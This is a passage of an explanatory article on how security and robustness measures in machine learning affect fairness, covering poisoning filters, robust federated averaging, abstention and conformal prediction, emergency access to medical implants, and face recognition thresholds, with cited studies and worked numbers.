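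However, only about 8% of those images were poisoned. Even if the defence removed every poisoned image, it would also discard more than a third of the honest data. A minority with no examples among the 250 trusted images could easily be among the discarded data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a trusted set with enough examples from every group might prevent this, but they note that such sets are hard to collect and to keep free of poison.

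Another option is to compare each record with others from the same group. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, trained classifiers on the Adult income data to have equal true positive rates for men and women. Under one attack, a standard filter that deletes records far from their neighbours lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 65.5%. Their defence instead searches for outliers separately within each combination of sex and income class, so a record isn't suspicious merely because its group is unusual. It then retrains the model without the suspect records and checks on clean data whether accuracy and fairness have improved. This requires a clean validation set and group labels for the training data. JTT and GEORGE are designed to work without those group labels.

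### Hospitals that train a model together

Privacy law often prevents hospitals from pooling their records. Federated learning lets them train one model anyway. In the standard procedure, as Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe it, a server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the result, and the server takes an average weighted by the number of records:

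new model = sum over hospitals k of (n_k / n) × model_k,

where n_k is the number of records at hospital k and n is the total. The server repeats this many times. It never sees the records, so it cannot filter them. It can judge only the updates, meaning the changes to the model that each hospital proposes.

One malicious or compromised hospital can shift an average by any amount. Robust averaging limits the influence of outliers, for example by taking the median of each parameter instead of the average. Suppose four hospitals propose to raise a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth proposes 5. The average is 1.8 and the median is 1.0. Using the median protects the model if the fifth hospital is an attacker, but loses most of what the model could have learned from that hospital's patients if they simply differ from the others.

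In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) analysed how much error malicious participants can still cause under robust averaging. Some of this error remains however long training lasts, and the remaining error grows with the differences between honest participants. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that malicious updates become harder to identify as honest updates differ more from one another.

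Experiments have measured the harm to minorities. In a simulation with 100 participants, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that switching from the mean to the median lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points, while overall accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Other defences lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 to 55 points, with large variation between runs. *BOBA* (2022) reports that models trained with the median, or with Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, failed completely on some classes.

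*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) cites similar findings by Touat and Bouchenak, who observed demographic unfairness under robust averaging on tabular data. To see which institutions lose influence, Malkani tested eight averaging rules on three real medical collections: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. When the rules did not account for hospital size, most of them gave the least weight to the institution with the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the records. In the other two collections, the rules tended to give less weight to larger institutions.

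Weighting centres by size creates a different problem. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so the weighted median depended only on that centre and the other five had no effect on it. This means an attacker at the largest centre would control the model.

Malkani also separated the effect of an attacker's malicious updates from the effect of losing the honest data that hospital would have supplied. When the largest heart hospital was the attacker, the missing data lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points under the robust rules, while the malicious updates changed it by less than 3 points. A rule that mistakenly excluded an honest hospital of that size would therefore cause most of the harm of a successful attack.

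Making honest updates more alike can reduce the conflict. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), each participant keeps its own final layer and shares only the layers beneath it. Local differences then mostly affect the final layer, which the server does not average.

### Checking what an update is made of

Some federated systems deliberately give more influence to hospitals that the model serves badly. In q-fair federated learning, a hospital multiplies its update Δ by its loss F raised to a power q:

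u = F^q × Δ.

When q is 1, a hospital with four times the loss of another multiplies its update by a factor four times as large. But an attacker can also enlarge an update, and no one can tell from size alone why an update is large. A filter that rejects large updates will therefore tend to reject those from the hospitals where the model performs worst.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, address this by giving the server a small trusted dataset, with 20 labelled examples of each class. In each round, the server does the following:

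1. It calculates the update that the trusted examples of each class would produce on their own.
2. For each participant, it finds the mix of these class updates that best matches the submission, using no negative amounts.
3. It rejects submissions whose amounts add up to far more than the median.
4. It spends any rejections it has left on the submissions that the mix explains worst, and averages the rest.

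For example, a participant whose images are 80% cats and 20% dogs, with a loss of 2 and q at 1, should send about 1.6 times the cat update plus 0.4 times the dog update. These weights add up to 2, the factor by which the fairness rule has enlarged the update, and their proportions match a dataset that could exist. An update that pushes the model away from every class can't be produced by any such mix, so the server can reject it without penalising updates just for being large.

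Tests of FUSE used photographs, handwritten digits, handwritten characters and news articles. Each round had ten honest participants and four malicious ones, and the server could reject up to four submissions. Under the most damaging of seven attacks, FUSE was more accurate than the best competing method by 3.9 points on digits and 30.1 points on photographs. For photographs, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of participants was 63.6% with FUSE, compared with 30.5% under the competing method. Without an attack, FUSE was up to 2.6 points less accurate than the best method.

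The next table gives the range across the four datasets. High-loss participants are the fifth of honest participants for whom the model did worst.

| | Honest high-loss updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Filter based on size | 22.2–35.7% | 61.1–68.6% |
| BOBA | 0–5.6% | 14.3–36.8% |
| FUSE | 0–9.7% | 85.7–99.8% |

FUSE's 9.7% is an average over seven attacks on the news articles, and it did much worse against one of them. Under an attack that imitates the normal variation between honest updates, FUSE rejected none of the malicious submissions and 68% of the honest high-loss ones, whose contributors it was supposed to protect. The attack itself lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

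A server also has to rely on a guess about how many attackers there are. In one test on digits, Sun and colleagues kept the allowance at four rejections while reducing the number of attackers to zero. Accuracy held steady, but FUSE used the spare rejections on honest participants, and the share of the fairness weighting that survived fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. A hospital network that prepares for more attackers than it has would lose fairness with no visible drop in accuracy.

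An attacker who knows how FUSE works can also send updates that match a plausible mix of the trusted examples. On photographs, such an attack reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. A more basic limitation for medicine is that FUSE's guarantees assume participants differ only in how common each class is, not in what each class looks like. Skin cancer can look different on dark and light skin, and X-ray machines differ between hospitals. An honest hospital could therefore send an update that doesn't match any mix of the trusted examples.

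### Poisoning aimed at fairness

Some attackers may want to make a model unfair without making it less accurate. A malicious participant can do this by training its copy of the model to widen the gap between groups, and a defence that looks for falling accuracy will not detect it. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, cite an attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which one malicious participant increased the disparity in positive decisions by up to 90%. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) notes that a model without a defence is open to attacks on fairness, but that the defence can also introduce unfairness.

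Fairis makes a participant's influence depend on how unequal its model is. Each participant k reports F_k, the difference in true positive rates between two groups on its own data, from 0 to 1. The server then gives it the weight

(η − F_k) / (sum over all participants j of η − F_j),

where η is slightly more than 1. If three banks report differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 and η is 1.01, their weights are 43%, 43% and 15%. The server also caps the size of each update, because an attacker with a small weight could otherwise compensate by sending a huge one. A more biased participant always gets less weight, but never zero.

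Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis with three participants, one of them malicious. On credit card records from Taiwan, a moderate attack gave the attacker's model a 55-point gap in true positive rates but changed its accuracy by only about half a point. Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 41%, from an equal share of 33.3% to 19.8%. When a stronger attack changed accuracy by 3.8 points, Fairis cut the weight by 54%.

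On the Adult income data, Fairis failed against all but the strongest attack, giving the attacker slightly more than an equal share of the weight. The honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked fair by comparison. Limiting an attacker's weight does not guarantee fairer results for everyone else. Under the strongest attack on the Taiwan data, honest participants still had fairness gaps of 41 to 54 points with every method tested.

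Like outlier filters, Fairis can penalise honest participants. A hospital whose model detects disease poorly in a small minority will report a large gap and lose influence, even if its records are among the few from which the shared model could learn about that minority. Fairis guarantees the hospital a positive weight, so its records still contribute to training, but that weight may be very small.

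Fairis's most serious weakness is that it relies on participants to report their gaps honestly, and an attacker trying to corrupt the model would presumably misreport theirs. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that participants could prove their calculations cryptographically, but leave this to future work. Accurate reports can also hide a gap that appears only when the participants' data are combined. Suppose a model detects all 100 septic patients at one hospital, 99 of them men, and misses all 100 at another, 99 of them women. Each hospital reports a gap of zero, yet across the two hospitals the model detects 99% of the men and 1% of the women.

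## Who benefits when a model declines to answer uncertain cases?

A poisoning filter discards doubtful records before training. Similarly, a deployed model can decline to answer for patients it is unsure about and pass their cases to a person or a fallback system. Engineers call this abstention. It usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but most of the improvement tends to go to groups the model already serves well. Whether other groups gain or lose depends largely on what happens to the cases the model passes on.

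A model abstains when its confidence, often just the probability it assigns to its preferred answer, falls below a threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = Pr[ confidence ≥ τ ]

selective accuracy = Pr[ the answer is correct, given that confidence ≥ τ ].

At full coverage, the model answers every case. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, and it raises selective accuracy (accuracy on the answered cases) if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A hospital can also calculate coverage and selective accuracy separately for each group of patients.

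### Unequal gains

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured how abstention affects different groups. It used five datasets in which models were known to learn shortcuts, and defined each group by a combination of the correct answer and the shortcut feature.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
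| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird in photographs | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

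Average accuracy rose on all five datasets when models declined to answer uncertain cases. On MultiNLI, answering half as many cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. This cut the error rate by more than three-quarters for the second group but by less than a third for the worst group. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the more confident the model was about these people, the more likely it was to be wrong.

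In the X-ray data, the worst results were for patients who had fluid around the lungs but no device. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so patients without one are the most likely to be untreated, and perhaps undiagnosed. A model that relies on the tube therefore does worst on the patients who most need an accurate result. However, the researchers had selected the training images so that the device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. This made the shortcut stronger than in the original collection, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

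Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-performing group. Results were similar with a different measure of confidence.

### Confident errors

Suppose a model looks for fluid in 1,000 X-rays and relies partly on whether the patient has a chest tube. This shortcut misleads it on 100 patients who have fluid but no tube.

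| | Fluid but no tube | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 20 | 686 |
| Unsure and right | 40 | 142 |
| Unsure and wrong | 20 | 58 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 14 |
| Accuracy at full coverage | 60% | 92% |
| Accuracy on confident cases | 50% | 98% |
| Coverage if the model answers only confident cases | 40% | 78% |

If the model answers only when it is confident, its overall accuracy rises from 88.8% to 95.4%, but its accuracy on patients without a tube falls from 60% to 50%. Abstention raises accuracy for a group only if it removes a larger share of the group's errors than of its correct answers. It removes 50% of the errors and 67% of the correct answers for patients without a tube, because the missing tube often leads the model to predict with high confidence that there is no fluid, compared with 81% of the errors and 17% of the correct answers for everyone else.

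Jones and colleagues analysed this using the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. They proved that if a group's margins follow a normal distribution, or one of a broad family of other symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold for answering steadily improves accuracy for groups that start above 50% and steadily worsens it for those that start below. The figures below assume normal margins with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.

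| Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 84% | 96% |

The gap can widen even when both groups improve. For the groups that start at 60% and 84%, it grows from 24 points to 27. The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. It does not cover the bird and X-ray data, where the worst groups started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors.

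A large initial gap is also hard to close through abstention. Raising the threshold slightly from zero removes only borderline cases, so a group with many errors needs many borderline cases to benefit. If one group has an error rate of 35% and the other 5%, borderline cases must be at least seven times as concentrated in the first group for that group to do as well as it would with evenly spread abstentions.

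If two groups have the same distribution of margins, every abstention threshold affects them equally. Equal accuracy at full coverage does not guarantee similar margins, but when Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, which prioritises the worst-off group, both accuracy and margins became much more similar across groups. Abstention then consistently raised worst-group accuracy, although the models still fell slightly short of evenly spread abstention on the bird and X-ray data. This suggests that developers should reduce the accuracy gap before adding abstention.

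Abstention can also make a system fairer if developers design it for that purpose. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Schreuder and Chzhen showing that a model that has to decide every case cannot always satisfy equalised odds. It also cites methods that learn to balance abstentions across groups, but notes that checking only a few broad groups can leave disparities among smaller ones.

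### Answering with a list

Conformal prediction lets a model express doubt without withholding an answer altogether. The model returns a set of possible answers, which grows as the model becomes less certain. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the set then contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. The method works with any classifier:

1. Take n cases that played no part in training.
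2. Score each case by how poorly the model's output fits the true answer, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and call the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If the new patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. If q is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

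For a yes-or-no question, a prediction set that contains both answers amounts to an abstention. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that flags such cases for a clinician.

The 90% guarantee, or coverage, is an average over all patients. Coverage could be 92% for nine-tenths of them and 72% for the rest. Many researchers therefore recommend equal coverage, which developers can achieve by calculating a separate q for each group. But if the model is less accurate for one group, the only way to raise that group's coverage without changing the model or the scoring is to include more answers in its sets. A set of eight diagnoses may well contain the right one, but it gives a doctor little help in identifying it.

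Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this on 600 paid online participants. The tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, to identify it from a written biography, and to recognise an emotion in a voice recording. Some participants worked without help, while others saw ordinary prediction sets, sets with equal coverage, or sets from a non-conformal method that controls average set size. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

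The table compares age groups for photographs, and men and women for the other tasks. The benefit ratio is the improvement in the odds of a correct answer for the group helped most, divided by the improvement for the group helped least. A ratio of 1 means the groups benefit equally.

| | Photographs | Biographies | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap, ordinary sets (points) | 11.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
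| Coverage gap, equal-coverage sets (points) | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Gap in average set size, ordinary sets | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gap in average set size, equal-coverage sets | 3.16 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Benefit ratio, ordinary sets | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Benefit ratio, equal-coverage sets | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. The 9% fall was not statistically significant, so the consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

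Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the average size of the sets instead of coverage. That is sensible, but differences in set size do not fully explain unequal benefits. For biographies, the non-conformal method produced sets of almost the same size for men and women, with a gap of 0.01, yet its benefit ratio was 1.34, about as unequal as with equal coverage.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three tasks with language models in place of people and added a fourth, predicting income. Benefits were again more equal when gaps in set size were smaller, and less equal when coverage gaps were smaller. Calculating a separate q for each cluster of similarly difficult answers, rather than for each demographic group, was a promising alternative. The language models reproduced the direction of the human results but not their size. For voices, equal coverage gave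 one group 79% more benefit than the other when language models made the decisions, compared with 28% when people did. These simulations can help researchers choose methods to test, but they cannot replace a trial with doctors.

### What happens to deferred patients

In the X-ray example, suppose doctors review every case the model defers and get 90% of them right. Final accuracy rises from 60% to 74% for patients without a tube, and from 92% to 96% for everyone else. The gap between the groups shrinks from 32 points to 22, even though the gap in the model's accuracy on the cases it answers has grown. If doctors were right about only 60% of the deferred patients without a tube, that group's final accuracy would be 56%, worse than with no abstention. Either way, the doctors would not see the 20 patients whom the model confidently got wrong.

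Deferral often affects some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be most uncertain about underrepresented groups. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that a breast screening model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied a deferral rule to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The model classified the 38% of cases in which its prediction was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The strategy would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything, and recalled almost the same number of women.

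Deferral here meant the standard level of care, so women whose cases were deferred still got a reading of the usual quality. They may even have preferred it, since Verboom says most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Under this strategy, the AI would make 19% of recall decisions alone.

Reviewers also need time to read the deferred cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists and that newly recommended age groups will add to the workload. Verboom's team used examinations from 2003 to 2018, so their study cannot show how long deferred women would wait.

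When a model defers more often for one group of patients, that group waits longer on average. If review takes two hours, the deferral rates in the X-ray example mean an average delay of 72 minutes for patients without a tube and 27 minutes for everyone else. That difference may not matter in routine screening, but it could be dangerous in sepsis.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, tested COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model that labels a case "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from its reference cases. It did so for about 20% of predictions for non-septic patients and 8% for septic ones. At a second hospital system, it produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms per patient hour than a simpler neural network. But the researchers acknowledged that it was unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate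 case differently from a low-risk one. If staff treat them alike, abstaining on a septic patient has the same effect as missing the case.

A newer version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), sends uncertain cases to a language model instead of a person. When COMPOSER's score fell in an uncertain range, the language model searched the clinical notes. The system then raised an alarm only if severe sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggested a bacterial infection.

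In live use across 754 encounters in two emergency departments, 58.2% of the new system's alarms were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. Both caught 70.8% of cases. The new system avoids a queue for human review, but it may not help patients whose infection the doctors have overlooked, because the notes it relies on record what doctors noticed.

Evidence on whether human reviewers are fairer than models is limited. In Cresswell and colleagues' photograph task, unaided participants had difficulty with the same age groups as the model, but their accuracy varied less between groups. Radiologists' underdiagnosis rates also varied less between groups than those of CheXzero, the chest X-ray model. These results suggest that people can be somewhat fairer than models without being equally accurate for everyone. But the photograph task used online participants, the X-ray comparison used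 only three radiologists, and neither tested reviewers specifically on cases a model had deferred.

Reviewers also cannot correct errors in cases they never see. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examined the 70% of Norwegian examinations that an AI system scored as most clearly negative. These included 107 (1.8%) of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening and 625 of the 1,812 cancers that emerged between screening rounds, though radiologists had not detected those 625 at screening either.

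People can catch cases that a model confidently misses by checking its negative results as well as its uncertain ones. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, a simulation of liver cancer screening, the best strategy had radiologists review images that the AI had judged clear. This strategy still reduced their workload by 54.5%, and its sensitivity was no worse than the original procedure's by the study's criterion.

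### Attacks on abstention

An attacker can exploit abstention by making a model decline cases it would otherwise get right. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned training data caused a model to send many inputs to its fallback. In a hospital, needless deferrals could fill the review queue and delay care for patients whose cases really are uncertain.

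An attacker can also make a model falsely confident, which keeps its errors from reaching reviewers. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) describes both kinds of attack on conformal prediction. Small changes to an input can produce a short set that omits the true answer, or a set too long to be useful. The coverage guarantee no longer applies to altered inputs because they do not come from the same population as the cases used to calculate q.

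Adversarial training is an obvious defence, but Cresswell cites evidence that it makes models less certain overall, so prediction sets grow even for unaltered inputs. It can also make confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong. According to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a model may become more accurate under attack but make more errors on the cases it answers. The paper proposes training a model to keep both its answer and its uncertainty stable when someone alters the input.

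The institution that runs a model may itself abuse the option to abstain. A lender that wanted to avoid certain applicants could have its model report low confidence in their cases and send them through a slow manual review, without formally rejecting anyone. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention".

Rabanser and colleagues showed how to do it with an attack called Mirage. For the targeted people, Mirage trains the model to give the correct answer a probability of

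ε + (1 − ε)/C

and each other answer (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small number. With two answers and ε at 0.2, the correct answer gets 60% and the other 40%. The model still prefers the right answer, but any confidence threshold above 60% sends the case to review.

In one test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so comparing accuracy between groups in an audit would not have revealed the attack.

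Checking calibration can reveal the attack by showing that a model is right far more often than its confidence implies. In the loan test, accuracy and confidence differed by 11 percentage points in the targeted confidence range. The average difference across all cases rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 points, so an auditor needs to examine each range separately. Rabanser and colleagues' defence uses a cryptographic proof so an auditor can check calibration without seeing the model's parameters. It took 0.42 seconds per loan record but an estimated 333 seconds per face image, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

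The audit works only if its test data include enough of the targeted people, and poor calibration can also have innocent causes. Comparing deferral rates between groups is simpler, but a high rate may reflect genuine uncertainty. An auditor who finds a high rate still has to test whether the model's predictions for the deferred people were correct more often than its stated confidence implied.

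## When do security measures shut out people who need the system?

A failed security check may leave a legitimate user with no way in, whereas a model that abstains can pass the case to someone else. Some users, such as a doctor treating a stranger in an emergency, lack the right credential. Others are rejected despite having it, often in the form of their own face, because the check makes more mistakes about people like them.

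### Failing open and failing closed

Designers have to decide in advance whether a system will allow access (fail open) or block it (fail closed) when it cannot verify a user.

| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart implant that cannot verify a doctor's equipment | Any doctor can treat the patient, but an attacker can also change the settings | Attackers stay out, but an unfamiliar doctor may be unable to help |
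| Car that cannot verify its key | A driver with a damaged key can escape a wildfire, but a thief can take the car | The thief gets nothing, but the driver is stranded |

Failing closed mainly protects property in a car, but in an implant, failing closed and failing open each protect the same patient's life from a different danger. The best choice can also change from moment to moment. A parked car can reasonably refuse to start, but a car that loses contact with its key on a motorway should keep running.

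Whether an implant should open to someone who fails its security check depends on how likely and how harmful it is to lock out a legitimate user or admit an attacker, much like setting the threshold for a sepsis alarm. If either mistake could kill, the implant should open whenever the person who fails the check is more likely to be a legitimate user than an attacker. Medical emergencies are common and attacks on implants are very rare, which favours opening. But attacks may become more common once attackers learn that the device opens.

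### Emergency access to implants

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. Doctors adjust it by radio with an external device called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested a model that entered the US market in 2003. They recorded its signals, partly worked out its communications protocol, and used a software-controlled radio to imitate a programmer. They could read the patient's name and diagnosis, switch off treatments and command a shock. They could also keep the defibrillator's radio active, which might drain the battery.

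A stolen programmer would have made most of this easier, because no technical measure restricted its use to authorised staff. The researchers tested attacks only from a few centimetres away, and they knew of no patient harmed by an attack on an implant. Insulin pumps have had similar weaknesses. *Balancing Security and Safety* (James, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Jay Radcliffe's finding that an attacker could imitate one pump's wireless signals and trigger an unauthorised dose.

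Requiring proof of identity, such as a cryptographic key, to access a medical implant can prevent tampering but can also shut out emergency staff. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) describes an unconscious patient who arrives alone at an emergency room, perhaps abroad, with no identification. Staff need to find out what implant the patient has, read its data and perhaps change its settings. Before surgery, they must switch off an implanted defibrillator so that it does not deliver unintended shocks.

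If the patient's own clinic holds the only key to an implanted medical device, emergency staff have to contact that clinic in time. Denning, Fu and Kohno point out in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (2008) that a failed connection could prevent a life-saving operation. The patient could carry the key on a card or bracelet, but might lose it in the accident that caused the emergency.

### Ways to admit an unfamiliar doctor

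**Proximity.** The implant could accept any programming device that is touching the patient or very close. This is quick and needs no outside connection, but it gives anyone nearby the same access as a doctor. Denning and colleagues note that attackers have often extended the range of short-range radio, and that someone could hide equipment near a subway turnstile. Some proposals derive a key from the patient's heartbeat, which only a device in contact with the body should be able to measure, but cameras can detect pulse timing from a distance.

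Denning and colleagues proposed a wearable device called a Communication Cloaker. While a patient wears it, their medical implant ignores every programmer that the Cloaker has not approved. If a doctor removes the Cloaker, or if it breaks or runs out of power, the implant fails open and accepts any programmer.

An attacker can make the guardian seem to be missing by jamming its signals. Suppose the guardian sends the implant a message every 10 seconds, and the implant allows open access after three missed messages. A doctor who removes the guardian waits up to 30 seconds, and an attacker has to jam the signal for about as long. Waiting for more missed messages makes an attack harder but delays the doctor. Sending messages more often shortens the wait but uses more of the implant's battery. Denning and colleagues suggested that the guardian could detect jamming, warn the patient and jam the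 attacker. They tested the design only in a software simulation.

The Engineer's *Jamming transmitter protects medical implants from hackers* describes a similar shield from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts. This shield also depends on patients being willing to carry it.

An emergency override, or "break-glass" system, lets a doctor into a medical implant with a special code or procedure and records the access in an audit log. The log may deter insiders and help investigators, but it cannot undo a fatal change. If every hospital needs the code, thousands of people will know it, and the log may not show which of them used it. A separate code for each doctor would identify the user but would be easier to forget. James and colleagues warn that people make more errors with rarely used credentials under stress. An attacker might also fill the implant's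 small memory with false entries, so the log needs protection.

James and colleagues examine two further options. The manufacturer could authorise access remotely, but this takes time and requires a connection. The implant could also allow access when it detects an emergency, but its detection may be wrong. They conclude that no mechanism can maximise safety, security and accountability at once. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning from security research and studies of human error, and they did not measure how long any mechanism delays treatment.

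James and colleagues' most useful suggestion may be to limit what emergency access allows. For example, an unfamiliar doctor could read data and suspend treatment, but would still need a key to make permanent changes. This would let the doctor in and reduce the damage an attacker could do, although suspending treatment can kill some patients. They also want regulators to set a maximum delay for emergency access and require devices to log every override, including failed attempts.

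Patients' preferences matter because a guardian can't protect a patient who doesn't carry it. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) showed models of eight security systems to people with heart implants. The table gives the opinions of 11 of them on six of the systems.

| System | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password on a medical bracelet | 0 | 3 | 0 |
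| Password in a visible tattoo | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Basic guardian wristband | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guardian wristband that also calls for help | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Implant that opens when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital device that unlocks the implant by touch | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The basic wristband performed the same security function as the wristband that called for help, but nobody liked it. Patients wanted a medical benefit in return for the inconvenience. They also worried that a hospital might lack the equipment to scan a tattoo or unlock an implant by touch. One Jewish patient associated tattoos with concentration camps, so a technically sound measure can still exclude people for cultural reasons. The sample is far too small to rank the systems, but no single system suited everyone in it. Offering several would please more patients, but emergency staff would then have to recognise and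 operate them all.

### Devices that make their own decisions

James and colleagues leave AI control out of their review, but some of the same mechanisms could apply to an implant that adjusts its own treatment. An insulin pump with a learned controller, for example, could set doses from a glucose sensor's readings without a person's command. A lock on the pump's settings would not stop an attacker who falsified those readings.

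If an insulin pump cannot verify a glucose reading, acting on the reading could cause an overdose, but stopping insulin could also be dangerous. A preset dose within safe limits may be better than either. An emergency doctor needs to be able to suspend the controller, because it could otherwise reverse the doctor's change at the next reading.

An implant that unlocks when it detects an emergency already relies on a classifier. Suppose it checks the patient's condition every hour, wrongly detects an emergency in 0.1% of checks, and misses 5% of real emergencies. It would unlock needlessly about nine times a year and stay locked in one in 20 real emergencies. Requiring stronger evidence of an emergency would reduce needless unlocking but leave the implant locked in more real emergencies. The patients in Denning and colleagues' interviews noticed this weakness, and some objected that the implant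 had no manual override.

### Thresholds in face recognition

Identity checks based on the body, called biometric checks, also depend on a threshold. A face recognition system turns two photographs into lists of numbers and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make two kinds of error:

- A false match accepts two different people as the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold.
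- A false non-match rejects two photographs of the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine comparisons that score below the threshold.

Suppose that genuine users' scores in two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because the camera photographs its members badly. The operator sets a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine users in group A, which is 2.33 standard deviations below that group's average. The same threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations below group B's average, so the system rejects 3.4% of genuine users in group B.

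The operator then raises the threshold by half a standard deviation to keep out more impostors. The table assumes that impostors' scores are also normally distributed, with the same spread in both groups and an initial false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected, group A | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Genuine users rejected, group B | 3.4% | 9.2% |
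| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 80,000 |

The stricter threshold makes impersonation about eight times harder. It also rejects 24 more of every 1,000 genuine users in group A and 58 more of every 1,000 in group B. The gap between the groups' error rates widens while their ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.7, the same pattern as with the cat and car images. Under equal opportunity, an identity check would have to reject genuine users at the same rate in both groups.

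A rejection may not matter much if the user can try again. If errors on separate attempts were independent, a second try would reduce group B's 9.2% rejection rate to less than 1%. But poor lighting or a badly placed camera will often cause the same error again.

### What NIST has measured

In NIST's continuing evaluation of face recognition algorithms, the largest demographic differences are in false matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation of NIST results, includes a 2023 algorithm with a threshold intended to give a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000 overall. Among pairs of people from the same country, of the same sex and of similar age, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women up to the age of 20, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

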